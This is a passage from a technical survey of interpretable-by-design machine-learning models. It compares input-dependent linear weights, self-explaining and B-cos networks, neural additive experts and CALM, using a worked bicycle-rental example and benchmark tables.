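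Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, use a transformer as R and protect the curves differently. During training, they randomly leave out whole terms of the sum, including R. A curve then sometimes has to predict without R, so it cannot stay flat if its feature is informative. In simulations where the outcome included the product of all features, one version of the model recovered the true curves with an average R-squared between 0.62 and 0.92, depending on the number of features, compared with 0.27 to 0.80 for the EBM. On eight real datasets, adding the curves made no clear difference to the transformer's accuracy.

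Thielmann and colleagues also derive a limit on the error of each curve, but it gives weak assurance because the argument relies on draws in which dropout removes every term except that curve. With eight features and the 10% dropout rate of their simulations, this happens about once in 100 million draws, so the limit depends almost entirely on an added assumption about how the error is distributed. Each curve is also meant to estimate the average outcome at each value of its feature. If features are correlated, this average includes the influence of the others, so it doesn't show how the outcome would change if one feature moved while the rest stayed fixed.

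For any single prediction, a user of these models can see how much R added. But changing a feature also changes R, and the curves don't show how. The answers to the second and third reading questions then depend on an opaque model, even if the π-score is close to 1.

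## Linear models whose weights depend on the input

Instead of putting an unrestricted model next to readable terms, one can put the flexibility into the weights. The prediction still looks like a linear regression,

f(x) = θ₀(x) + θ₁(x)x₁ + … + θₚ(x)xₚ

but the model computes the constant θ₀ and the weights θ₁ to θₚ afresh for each input x, usually with a neural network. For any single case there is one weight and one contribution per feature, and the contributions and the constant add up exactly to the prediction. Interactions are possible too, because the weight of the hour can depend on the kind of day.

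### Weights that vary with one feature

Statisticians started with a restricted version. In a varying-coefficient model, each weight is a curve over one further variable u:

f(x, u) = a₀(u) + a₁(u)x₁ + … + aₚ(u)xₚ

The idea is old, but Fan and Zhang credit William Cleveland and colleagues (1991) and Hastie and Tibshirani (1993) with first exploring its full potential.

If the hour plays the role of u, the bicycle table becomes, with w = 1 on a working day and m = 1 at 8 am as before,

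rentals = (300 − 200m) + (−100 + 400m)w

The weight of a working day is −100 at 1 pm and +300 at 8 am, and each is the correct effect for its hour. At any fixed hour the model is an ordinary linear regression, so the data determine its weights in the usual way. A feature lowers the prediction wherever its curve falls below zero, assuming the feature doesn't also serve as u. However, every interaction has to involve u. A varying-coefficient model is a GA2M in which all surfaces share one feature and are linear in the other.

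### Why the form alone guarantees nothing

When every weight can depend on every feature, the predictions no longer determine the weights. All five models below reproduce the bicycle table. The number after each equals sign is the value at 8 am on a working day.

| Version | Constant | Weight of w | Weight of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product credited to m | 300 | −100 | −200 + 400w = +200 |
| Product credited to w | 300 | −100 + 400m = +300 | −200 |
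| Product split equally | 300 | −100 + 200m = +100 | −200 + 200w = 0 |
| Slopes as weights | 300 − 400wm = −100 | −100 + 400m = +300 | −200 + 400w = +200 |
| Everything in the constant | f(x) = 400 | 0 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 400. The first two rows come from changing the features in each of the two orders, starting from 1 pm on a day off.

The same freedom exists for any function. With p features, there are p + 1 numbers to choose for each input, and they have to satisfy only one equation. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, give the example y = x₁ + 3x₂. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4 the output is 14, and weights of 7 and 0 reproduce it just as well as the true weights of 1 and 3. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, concede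 that without further constraints their own design is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network.

We can always calculate a contribution, but the working day's is −100 in the first row and +300 in the second. Averaging over many cases doesn't remove this discrepancy. If all four combinations are equally common, the average absolute contribution is 50 for the kind of day and 100 for the hour in the first version, but 100 for both in the second.

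The weights also do not show how the prediction changes when the input changes. By the first row's weights, changing the working day to a day off, still at 8 am, removes a contribution of −100 and should raise the prediction from 400 to 500. The model actually predicts 100, because changing w also changes the weight of m from +200 to −200. The second row gives the right answer for this change but the wrong one for a change in the hour. The fourth row is right about either change alone, but if both features change, it gives −100 instead of 300.

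General statements fail in a less obvious way. In the first version, the weight of w is −100 for every input. In a linear regression, this would mean that a working day always lowers the prediction. Here a working day raises it by 300 at 8 am, because w also affects the weight of m. So even when a feature's weight is constant, the feature's effect can't be inferred from it unless one knows what the other weights depend on.

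Ordinary networks already have this form. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* shows that the output of a ReLU network without biases is exactly the sum of each input times its slope. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) finds a similar form for language models with up to 70 billion parameters, without retraining them. Many of the nonlinear functions in these models contain a linear factor. For example, the Swish function multiplies z by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z. At z = 2 this number is about 0.88, and freezing it there makes it a fixed weight on z. Freezing all such numbers at their values for one text turns the whole model into a linear map that reproduces its output for that text with a relative error of about one in a million.

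The map holds only for that exact text. Its weights also aren't slopes. At z = 2, Swish has a weight of about 0.88 and a slope of about 1.09. For a small Llama model with 3 billion weights, the map contains a matrix of 3,072 by 3,072 numbers for each token. Golden still found some structure in these matrices, but only by analyzing them further. A few directions account for most of their effect, and many of those correspond to words related to the likely next token.

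### The stability penalty

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining neural networks add a constraint on the weights. In general, the model is

f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x)

where each hᵢ(x) measures how strongly some concept is present, such as a diagonal stroke in an image of a digit. The concepts can be learned, or they can simply be the original features. In the second case, the product rule gives the slope for feature i as

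∂f/∂xᵢ = θᵢ(x) + [∂θ₀/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ xⱼ·∂θⱼ/∂xᵢ]

The bracket is the part of the effect that goes through the constant and the weights. It is zero in a linear regression. For w in the first version of the bicycle model it is 400 at 8 am, the difference between the true slope of +300 and the weight of −100. Training adds the overall size of these differences to the prediction error:

prediction error + λ·‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

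Here ∇f(x) is the list of slopes and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (With learned concepts, the formula multiplies θ(x) by the slopes of the concepts.) The penalty is meant to make each weight an accurate measure of how the output responds to a small change in its feature.

A zero penalty does not ensure that the weights stay the same a short distance away. A ReLU network without biases, written with its slopes as weights, has no penalty inside any linear region, yet its weights jump at every boundary. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore measure stability separately. They search the neighbourhood of x for the input x′ that gives the largest ratio

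‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

and find lower values for their networks than for several post-hoc methods on every dataset they compare. In one of their examples, a little noise in an image changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001 but visibly changed the post-hoc explanations.

The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly in their experiments. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without it and 98.7% at the strongest setting. On the COMPAS data, a self-explaining network reached 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. A moderate penalty sometimes improved accuracy, but stronger ones reduced it. There is reason to expect this drop, since *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that more stable weights bring the model closer to a plain linear one, which cannot represent interactions.

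Stable weights do not guarantee stable explanations if the concepts are learned. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) constructed inputs that considerably changed the explanation without changing the output. Although the weights were stable, the explanation changed because the first stage of the model, which computes the concepts, was unstable.

### Linear models from a hypernetwork

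A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another model. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, trained one to produce a linear model of the original features for each case. ("Mesomorphic" here means both deep and linear.) Their only constraint is a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, meant to leave few features with a noticeable weight.

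On 35 classification datasets, the accuracy of this design did not differ significantly from that of a similar network without generated weights, or from that of CatBoost, a boosted-tree program. Kadra and colleagues describe the explanations as a "free lunch". However, similar accuracy is to be expected because this form can represent any function, and it does not show whether the weights are meaningful.

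Their more relevant evidence comes from a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, where the full model classified every point correctly. The linear model generated for one point classified 84% of its neighbours correctly when the test used ten from each class, and 77% when it used 100 or more. The generated models therefore apply to some extent beyond the point they were generated for, but they are clearly less accurate there than the full model. Kadra and colleagues justify a feature's contribution as the change in output from setting that feature to zero, but their formula keeps the weights of the original input. The actual model would compute new weights, as in the bicycle example.

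Hammer and colleagues argue that the penalty on absolute weights makes matters worse. The cheapest way to produce a given output is to put all of it on the feature with the largest value, or in the constant if every feature is smaller than 1. In their example with the output of 14, the true weights have a total size of 4, while weights of 0 and 3.5 give the same prediction for 3.5. (The weights of 7 and 0 that they use as an illustration would cost more than the true ones.)

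To test this, they generated data from y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus noise and read the weights at an arbitrary point, x₁ = −0.095 and x₂ = −0.333.

| | Test error | Constant | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function, slopes as weights | 0.0100 | 0.968 | 0.667 | 0.905 |
| Original design | 0.0115 | 0.593 | −0.005 | 0.009 |
| With local fidelity penalty | 0.0118 | 0.968 | 0.656 | 0.913 |

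The original design predicted almost as well as possible, but it put nearly all of the prediction into the constant term. A reader would conclude that neither feature matters for this input.

The last row shows their solution. For each training case x, the program creates K artificial points x̃ₖ between x and similar cases. The linear model generated for x has to predict the full model's output at those points, and training penalises the average of

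[f(x̃ₖ) − (θ₀(x) + Σ θⱼ(x)x̃ₖⱼ)]²

This approach has the same aim as the stability penalty, but works over a distance instead of at a single point. It also avoids computing second derivatives during training, which would take a lot of memory.

On a benchmark with abrupt jumps, the new penalty reduced the error in predicting local changes from 3.95 to 0.13. LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a small linear model around one case, had an error of 3.20. The comparison favours the new design because it is trained to minimise nearly the same error. On a smoother nonlinear benchmark, the new design's contributions still had no correlation with Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a prediction among features, though LIME's correlation was only 0.13.

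Across seven real datasets, the average AUC rose from 0.808 to 0.818. CatBoost reached 0.829 and logistic regression 0.820, so these datasets give little evidence that the extra flexibility helped. Hammer and colleagues also do not settle how to divide interactions between the weights. For the bicycle model, their penalty favours the version with slopes as weights, which includes the interaction of 400 in both weights and subtracts it once from the constant.

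### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, change the units of the network instead of adding a penalty. An ordinary unit computes a weighted sum, which equals the length of the weight vector times the length of the input times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit fixes the length of its weight vector v at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B:

B-cos(x; v) = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, v)|ᴮ · sgn(cos(x, v))

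This equals multiplying x by the weights |cos(x, v)|ᴮ⁻¹·v, so each layer is a linear map whose weights depend on its input. The maps of successive layers combine into a single matrix W(x), and the network's output is W(x)x.

The units have no bias, so the contributions account for the entire output. An input coded as zero cannot contribute anything, so Böhle and colleagues give each colour value r a second channel, 1 − r, to let dark pixels count as evidence too. The bicycle model would similarly need columns for days off and for 1 pm.

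The exponent B encourages the weights to align with the input. A unit's output can never exceed ‖x‖, and it reaches this limit only if v points in the same direction as x. Training increases the outputs for the correct class, which pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class. When B is well above 1, a unit responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights. The effect is milder at the values used in practice. If the cosine between v and x is 0.6, the output is 77% of its B = 1 value when B = 1.5, and 60% when B = 2.

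The architecture fixes how to compute W(x), so training cannot freely reassign credit while leaving the layers unchanged. This addresses the objection that any network can be written as W(x)x. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to graph neural networks, adds that ReLU networks can be rewritten the same way, but their weights generally do not reveal which input patterns they align with.

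The alignment of the weights with the input still does not show how the output responds to a change in each feature. For example, when a single unit with B = 2 and v = (1, 0) receives the input (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 5 × 0.6² = 1.8. The weights are (0.6, 0), so the first feature contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0. Raising the second feature from 4 to 5 turns the input away from v and lowers the output to about 1.54, even though that feature's contribution is still 0.

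On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the B-cos version of one standard network was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the original, while those of three others were 1.6, 1.1 and 1.9 points less accurate. Böhle and colleagues tried longer training on only one network, and it eliminated the difference. On a smaller image dataset, accuracy fell from 93.8% at B = 1.25 to 92.4% at B = 2.5, while the explanations located the relevant part of an image more accurately. Training and prediction took up to 60% longer.

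*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) converted BERT and two related language models to B-cos form for classifying texts. The conversion removed all biases and replaced the linear maps with B-cos ones at B = 1.5, and the resulting models were then trained on each task. For BERT, accuracy fell by about one point on news topics and hate speech, and from 94.06% to 89.85% on film reviews. Further general training on text before the task training raised accuracy on film reviews to 91.75%.

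The explanations were tested by masking the tokens with the largest contributions and measuring how far the predicted probability fell. A larger fall indicates a better explanation.

| Explanation | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best post-hoc method on ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| Input times slope on B-cos BERT | 26.9 | 61.7 | 44.9 |
| B-cos contributions on B-cos BERT | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

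The last two rows are for explanations of the same model, so the choice of weights matters even when the predictions are identical. But part of the advantage over ordinary BERT comes from the model rather than the explanation, since LIME also scored higher on the B-cos model than on ordinary BERT (58.0 compared with 45.0 on news topics).

A higher exponent makes the model depend on fewer words, which can be the wrong ones. Human annotators had labelled 49% of the test comments containing the word "black" as hateful or offensive. Ordinary BERT flagged 53% of them, and the B-cos version flagged 60% at B = 1, 57% at B = 1.5 and 74% at B = 2.5. Wang and colleagues note that the explanations make such errors easier to spot. They tested only text classifiers. Others have since applied the design to image generation, and *FaCT* (2025) combines it with sparse autoencoders to trace an output through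 learned concepts back to the input.

### Weights tied to other cases

All of these models produce a new list of weights for every case. *NIMO* (2025) instead keeps one global list of linear weights and uses a network to correct them for individual cases. The global weights describe the effect of each feature at the average input. In the bicycle function, with all combinations equally common, these effects are +100 for a working day and 0 for 8 am. They are a well-defined summary, but the interaction appears only in the corrections.

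Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, return to fitting the weights to data. Their method uses TabICLv2, a foundation model for tables, in the following way:

1. Fit one linear model to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole training set.
2. For a new case, find the training cases that TabICLv2 represents most similarly.
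3. Fit a second linear model to what the first one leaves unexplained in those cases, giving more weight to the most similar.
4. Add the two sets of weights and use the sum to predict the new case.

The second model has to fit many cases at once, so its weights are more constrained than those generated by a hypernetwork that only has to get one sum right. In 386 evaluations on classification datasets, the method was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266.

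The weights can still be poor guides to what would happen if a feature changed. Suppose the most similar cases to a working day at 8 am are all working days, at both hours. The second model can learn the correct effect of the hour on such days, +200. But the kind of day does not vary among these cases, so its weight stays at the global model's +100, although the true difference at 8 am is +300. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions do not show how a feature influences the choice of similar cases or the weights fitted to them.

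## Several curves for each feature, chosen by the other features

A model that computes new weights for every case gives a reader nothing fixed to plot in advance. Two designs from 2026 are more restricted. They give each feature a small, fixed set of curves, and the other features determine only how the model uses them. In the bicycle example, the hour could have one curve for working days and another for days off. Each feature still makes a single contribution to a prediction, as in a GAM, but that contribution can depend on the other features. Neural additive experts (NAE) blend a feature's curves in proportions that a network computes, while conditionally additive local models (CALM) use a short rule to pick one curve.

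### Blending curves with a gate

Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, give each feature K small networks, or experts, that receive only that feature. Expert k of feature i outputs a number gᵢₖ(xᵢ), so one could plot each expert as a curve. A separate part of the model, the gate, receives all features. For each case, the model does the following:

1. Compute a score for each expert, φᵢₖ = μᵢₖ + Σⱼ aᵢₖⱼ(xⱼ), where μᵢₖ is a constant and each aᵢₖⱼ is a learned function of one feature.
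2. Turn the scores of each feature's experts into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax formula rᵢₖ = exp(φᵢₖ) / Σₗ exp(φᵢₗ).
3. Average the feature's experts with these weights to get its contribution, oᵢ = Σₖ rᵢₖ·gᵢₖ(xᵢ).
4. Add the contributions to a constant. The result is the prediction.

With one expert per feature, every weight is 1 and the model is a GAM. Two experts are enough to represent a product. For example, the bicycle table equals 250 + 50s + 100st, where s is +1 on a working day and −1 on a day off, and t is +1 at 8 am and −1 at 1 pm. Suppose the hour has two experts, 200t and −200t. On a working day the gate assigns them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so at 8 am the hour contributes 0.75 × 200 − 0.25 × 200 = 100. On a day off the weights are reversed and the contribution is −100. To produce these weights, the two experts' scores need to differ by only ln 3, or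 about 1.1.

For a general product u(xᵢ)v(xⱼ), two experts output C·u(xᵢ) and −C·u(xᵢ), and the gate sets the difference between their weights to v(xⱼ)/C. The constant C must exceed the largest absolute value of v, because softmax weights never reach 0 or 1. Sums of such products can approximate any continuous surface over two features, so an NAE with enough experts can approximate any GA2M. It can also represent higher-order interactions, because the softmax combines scores from all features.

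In one simulation, the outcome was 2·sin(πx₁)·cos(πx₂) + ½x₁² + ½x₂² plus noise, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The first term averages zero when either feature is held fixed, and its variance is 1, so no additive model can have a root-mean-square error below 1. The NAM's error was 1.011, close to that limit, and the NAE's was 0.131.

### Bands, additivity and the penalty

The plot for a feature shows the highest and lowest expert output at each value. The feature's contribution is a weighted average of the expert outputs, so it stays within this range for every possible input, including combinations that never occur in the training data. But the range can be wider than necessary. In the bicycle model above, it runs from −200 to +200 at 8 am, although the hour never contributes more than 100 in either direction.

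To control the experts, Xiong and colleagues add a penalty to the prediction error:

λ · average of (gᵢₖ(xᵢ) − mean output of feature i's experts)²

The average covers all cases, features and experts. A larger λ pulls a feature's experts together, which narrows the feature's band. If the experts for every feature give the same output, the gate has no effect and the model is a GAM.

The paper measures how close a model is to this limit by its additivity, the average over features of

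Var(E[oᵢ | xᵢ]) / Var(oᵢ)

with a small constant added above and below the line to avoid division by zero. Each ratio is the share of the variation in a feature's contribution that the feature's own value accounts for. In the bicycle model the share is 1 for the kind of day, which always contributes 50s, and 0 for the hour, which contributes 100st. The average is 0.5. But the kind of day could carry the interaction instead and contribute 50s + 100st, with nothing left for the hour. The shares would then be 0.2 and 1, and the average 0.6. Since the predictions are identical, additivity partly measures how the model happens to divide the credit.

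The following results are for California house prices.

| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additivity | 0.522 | 0.562 | 0.639 | 0.897 | 1.000 |
| Share of the band that contributions cover | 0.860 | 0.953 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.451 | 0.451 | 0.458 | 0.515 | 0.582 |

A small penalty tightens the bands without reducing accuracy, because it discourages experts from spreading further apart than the gate requires. Making the model nearly additive raises the error substantially. When additivity reaches 1, the model no longer outperforms a GAM, and its error of 0.582 is slightly higher than the 0.572 of a NAM on the same data. Xiong and colleagues state as a theorem that additivity never falls as λ grows. Their proof covers only the spread between the experts, although additivity did rise at every step in this experiment.

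### Benchmark results

The benchmarks use four experts per feature and λ = 0.1. XGBoost is a widely used program that fits boosted trees over all features. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher is better in the AUC columns.

| Model | House prices (RMSE) | Song years (MSE) | MIMIC-II (AUC) | MIMIC-III (AUC) | Income (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAM | 0.572 | 85.25 | 0.834 | 0.813 | 0.910 | 0.977 |
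| EBM | 0.559 | 85.81 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.927 | 0.974 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.492 | 83.16 | 0.848 | 0.821 | 0.928 | 0.982 |
| NAE | 0.451 | 78.66 | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.927 | 0.982 |
| Fully connected network | 0.501 | 78.48 | 0.835 | 0.815 | 0.914 | 0.981 |
| XGBoost | 0.443 | 78.53 | 0.844 | 0.819 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

The NAE improves most clearly on curve-only models in predicting house prices and song years. For house prices, it closes 93% of the gap between the EBM and XGBoost and is more accurate than the EBM with pairs. The gain is smaller on MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records. On the other three datasets, the NAE's lead over the better of the two curve-only models is no larger than the variation between test folds.

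The other models' errors for house prices match those in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan, 2022) to three decimals. Xiong and colleagues therefore probably took these figures from that paper, in which case the NAE is the only model in that column that they tuned themselves. Tuning could explain small differences between the models, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 0.451 and 0.572.

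### Does one plot per feature explain the model?

Xiong and colleagues count one component per feature in an NAE's explanation, compared with one for every pair of features in a GA2M, because each NAE prediction is a sum of one contribution per feature. Any linear model with input-dependent weights also predicts with such a sum. The plots explain the predictions only if they also show what determines each contribution.

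One of their experiments suggests that they do not. When each feature's gate received only that feature, the error for house prices was 0.553, about the same as the EBM's. Almost all of the gain over a GAM therefore comes from the links between features inside the gate, which the plots leave out. With 8 features and 4 experts each, the gate contains 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 functions aᵢₖⱼ, and the experts add another 32 curves. To work out a prediction by hand, a reader would need all of these and the softmax formula. A GA2M with every pair has 8 curves and 28 surfaces. Both the number of functions in the gate and the number of pairs grow with the square of the number of features.

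At the benchmark setting, additivity for house prices is 0.562, so on average 44% of the variation in a feature's contribution comes from the other features. For example, the band is wide for longitudes between −120 and −119, and most houses lie near its lower edge. The paper needs a second plot, a map of longitude and latitude, to show that the contribution is positive on the coast and can be negative elsewhere at the same longitude.

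A narrow band can also mislead, because a feature's band shows how the other features affect its contribution but not how it affects theirs. In the bicycle model, a working day adds 300 rentals at 8 am and subtracts 100 at 1 pm, because the kind of day also controls the hour's gate. But the plot for the kind of day has no band, just +50 for a working day and −50 for a day off, which suggests that a working day always adds 100 rentals.

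The gate also makes the model larger. The NAE has 37,000 more weights than a NAM on the housing data, which has 8 features, and 4.2 million more on the song data, which has 90. In both cases, most of the added weights are in the gate. In a test with 128 features, the NAE took 43 seconds to train, compared with 17 seconds for a NAM and 19 minutes for a NAM with every pair of features.

Xiong and colleagues also tried a gate that selects a subset of experts and weights them equally, so each feature value has a finite list of possible contributions. This hardly reduced accuracy, but with 16 of 32 experts active, the list has about 601 million entries. A reader can follow the choice only if there are few options and a rule for when each applies.

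### Choosing a curve by rule

CALM, introduced in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, meets both conditions:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ^(r)(xᵢ)

Here r is the index of the curve that applies to feature i. A small decision tree over the other features determines r, using conditions such as "working day" or "temperature below 12 degrees". The default depth of two allows up to four curves per feature. Earlier tree-based varying-coefficient models have a similar structure but use a slope in each region instead of a curve.

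The algorithm finds the rules first and fits the curves afterwards:

1. Train an accurate opaque model, by default XGBoost, as a reference. It serves only to find the regions.
2. For each training case and each feature, vary the feature, hold the rest of the case fixed, record the reference model's predictions and subtract their average. This gives one curve per case. The feature's heterogeneity is the root-mean-square distance between these curves and their average.
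3. Grow a tree for every feature whose heterogeneity is at or above the median. At each step, try splitting the cases on every other feature and choose the split that reduces heterogeneity most. Accept it only if the reduction is at least 5% and each side keeps at least ten cases.
4. Select among the trees. Starting with none, keep adding the tree that most improves the R-squared of a simple sum of averaged curves, measured against the reference model's predictions. Stop when the best remaining tree would add less than one percentage point.
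5. Fit the final curves to the real outcomes by boosting, as in an EBM, but update each curve using only the cases in its region.

In the bicycle table, the second step gives the hour a curve that is +100 at 8 am and −100 at 1 pm on working days, and the reverse on days off. The average curve is flat and the heterogeneity is 100, which splitting on the kind of day reduces to 0. The kind of day also has a heterogeneity of 100, which splitting on the hour removes, so the third step produces two trees for a single interaction.

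The fourth step removes such duplicates. Without a tree, the sum of averaged curves has an R-squared of 0.2, like any additive fit to this table. With either tree alone, R-squared is 1. With both trees, the sum counts the interaction twice and R-squared falls back to 0.2, so the algorithm keeps only one.

The paper proves that an idealised version of the last step converges to the least-squares fit when the trees are fixed. There is no such guarantee for the trees, which the algorithm builds one split at a time. If the hour's effect depended on a combination of two features but on neither alone, no first split would reduce the effect's heterogeneity, so the algorithm would make no splits.

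### Hidden jumps

In a CALM trained on the Bike Sharing data with trees of depth one, the hour feature has one curve for working days and another for days off. On a working day, 8 am adds 246 rentals to the prediction, while on a day off it subtracts 122. To find either number, a reader checks whether it is a working day and then reads the matching curve.

Predicting the effect of a change in the hour is harder, because the hour can also appear in another feature's tree. When the hour crosses a threshold in that tree, the other feature switches to a different curve and its contribution jumps, even though its value has not changed. The hour's own curves don't show this jump, so the plot marks the threshold with a vertical line and gives the range of the jump. In this model the line is at 6.5, so going from 6 to 7 am adds between 36 and 334 rentals to the change along the hour's own curve,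 depending on the other features.

Suppose the algorithm has kept the hour's tree for the bicycle table. The constant is 250, and the kind of day contributes +50 on working days and −50 on days off. The hour contributes +100 at 8 am and −100 at 1 pm on working days, and the reverse on days off. No other tree splits on the hour, so the hour's curves give the exact effect of moving from 8 am to 1 pm, which is −200 on a working day and +200 on a day off. Changing a day off to a working day raises the kind of day's own contribution by 100, but it also switches the hour's curve. This switch adds a hidden jump of +200 at 8 am and −200 at 1 pm, so the total change is +300 at 8 am and −100 at 1 pm.

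The contributions are not unique either. The next table shows three CALMs, each with a constant of 250, that reproduce the bicycle table, and lists their contributions for 8 am on a working day.

| Version | Kind of day | Hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two curves for the hour | +50 | +100 |
| Two curves for the hour, which include the level of each kind of day | 0 | +150 |
| Two curves for the kind of day | +150 | 0 |

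The first two differ only by constants that move between features. The paper notes that such moves never affect predictions or the differences between them. Its centring rule does not prevent these moves, because it sets only the average over all of a feature's curves to zero. The third arises if the algorithm keeps the other tree, which fits the table equally well. CALM therefore makes contributions easy to look up, but it divides an interaction between features by convention, as a reader of a GA2M would have to.

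### Accuracy and size

The paper first tests CALM on three artificial datasets of 1,000 cases each. In the first, the effect of x₃ follows part of a sine curve if x₂ is positive and part of a cosine curve if x₂ is negative. In the second, one feature's effect follows one of four waves, depending on the signs of two other features. In the third, the outcome contains the product log|x₂|·sin(πx₃/2), so each feature's effect changes gradually with the other's value. The paper reports R-squared on held-out cases.

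| | EBM | EBM with pairs | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two curves, one threshold | 0.731 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Four curves, two thresholds | 0.476 | 0.711 | 0.990 |
| Gradual interaction | 0.531 | 0.972 | 0.958 |

The first two datasets have exactly the form that CALM assumes, so they mainly show that the algorithm can find the right rules if such rules exist. In the second, the interaction involves three features and no set of pairs can represent it. The third is a harder test because CALM has to approximate a gradual change in steps, and it does slightly worse there than the EBM with pairs.

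The real datasets consist of 10 classification and 14 regression tasks. A difference counts in the table only if it exceeds one standard deviation across test folds.

| CALM compared with | Classification: better / similar / worse | Regression: better / similar / worse |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 3 / 7 / 0 | 8 / 6 / 0 |
| EBM with pairs | 0 / 7 / 3 | 1 / 5 / 8 |
| XGBoost | 1 / 5 / 4 | 2 / 1 / 11 |

By this standard CALM was never worse than a GAM, although its average accuracy was slightly below the EBM's on three classification datasets, two of which have fewer than 350 cases. On the Bike Sharing data the errors were 100.2 for the EBM, 62.4 for CALM, 54.8 for the EBM with pairs and 39.4 for XGBoost, so using four curves per feature gave most of the reduction in error that adding pairs did. On the California house price data, CALM closed only about 30% of the gap between the EBM and XGBoost,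 probably because of location, since a few thresholds can only roughly divide up a coastline.

In return, CALM gives people less to read. It adds an average of about eight curves to the GAM's one per feature, while the EBM adds about 15 surfaces, and in the paper's user study people answered more questions correctly with the curves. These numbers vary a lot between datasets. For predicting the output of a power plant, no tree passed the selection, so CALM was a plain GAM. For predicting the energy use of appliances, CALM added 35 curves and was still less accurate than the EBM with pairs, which added 26 surfaces. Fitting CALM on a laptop took an average of 24 seconds for classification and 37 for regression, about twice as long as fitting an EBM without pairs.

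### Deeper trees and refitted trees

Each additional level of depth can double the number of curves. The following figures are medians, and the shares of the gap cover only the 17 datasets where XGBoost clearly beat the GAM. A conditional interaction is a feature paired with another feature that appears in the first feature's tree.

| Depth | Gap closed: classification | Gap closed: regression | Conditional interactions: classification | Conditional interactions: regression |
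|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 31% | 37% | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 41% | 49% | 10.8 | 9.6 |

At the default depth, CALM closes about a third of the gap. On the Bike Sharing data, the error keeps falling as depth increases, reaching 48.7 at depth six, which is lower than the EBM with pairs. But the hour feature already has eight curves at depth three, which makes its plot much harder to understand at a glance. On the Adult income data, where there is no gap to close, deeper trees add interactions without improving accuracy.

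The trees can also change when someone refits the model. Any two of the five training sets used in cross-validation share three quarters of their cases, but the number of conditional interactions still varied between them on some datasets. It averaged 4.4 on the COMPAS data, with a standard deviation of 2.1, and 2.0 on California house prices, with a standard deviation of 0.9. On a dataset of departing customers it was nearly constant, averaging 10.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4.

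Models with the same number of interactions can still have different rules. If two features are strongly correlated, a tree may split on either of them. And if two features interact, a small change in the data can decide which of them gets the tree. In the bicycle example, giving the tree to the other feature would change the hour's contribution at 8 am on a working day from +100 to 0 without changing any prediction. Some trees also matter little for accuracy. Halving the threshold for selecting trees added about two interactions per model, but accuracy did not change by more than the variation between folds on any dataset.

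### A smooth gate or an explicit rule

For the first reading question, both designs give one number per feature, and that number depends on how the model divides interactions. A person can look up a feature's contribution in a CALM by checking at most two conditions at the default depth. But an NAE's plot shows only the range of a feature's contribution, so a computer has to run the gate to find the value.

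In both designs, the feature's own plot is not enough to answer the second question, about the effect of a change. With a CALM, a reader who knows all of a case's values can still calculate the effect exactly, by taking the change along the feature's own curve and adding the difference between the old and new curves of any feature that switches. In an NAE, changing one feature can shift every gate and so every contribution, so the only practical way to find the effect is to run the model again. However, the NAE's smooth gate avoids the jumps that a CALM's prediction can make when a numerical feature moves slightly across a threshold. If the real effect changes gradually, as in the third artificial dataset, such a jump is an artefact of the CALM's rule.

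The designs differ most clearly on the third question. In a CALM, raising a feature never lowers the prediction if all of its curves rise and none of its hidden jumps can be negative. A reader can check both conditions on a single plot, though they aren't necessary, since a steep rise in the curve could make up for a downward jump. An NAE's plot doesn't allow such a check, because raising a feature can lower the prediction through the other features' gates, even if its own curve rises and has no band. CALM's check becomes less conclusive as its trees get deeper. In the Bike Sharing model, the hour's only hidden jump at depth one is always positive. At depth two, two of its three jumps can be positive or negative, and at depth three all of them can.

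## Networks built from one-variable functions or from products

In CALM and neural additive experts, each feature has several curves, and the other features determine which is used. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) are built entirely from curves, with the outputs of some becoming the inputs of others. Bilinear layers instead produce interactions by multiplying two weighted sums. A person can describe each part of a KAN or bilinear layer exactly, but a prediction may depend on a great many parts.

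### A theorem about curves and sums

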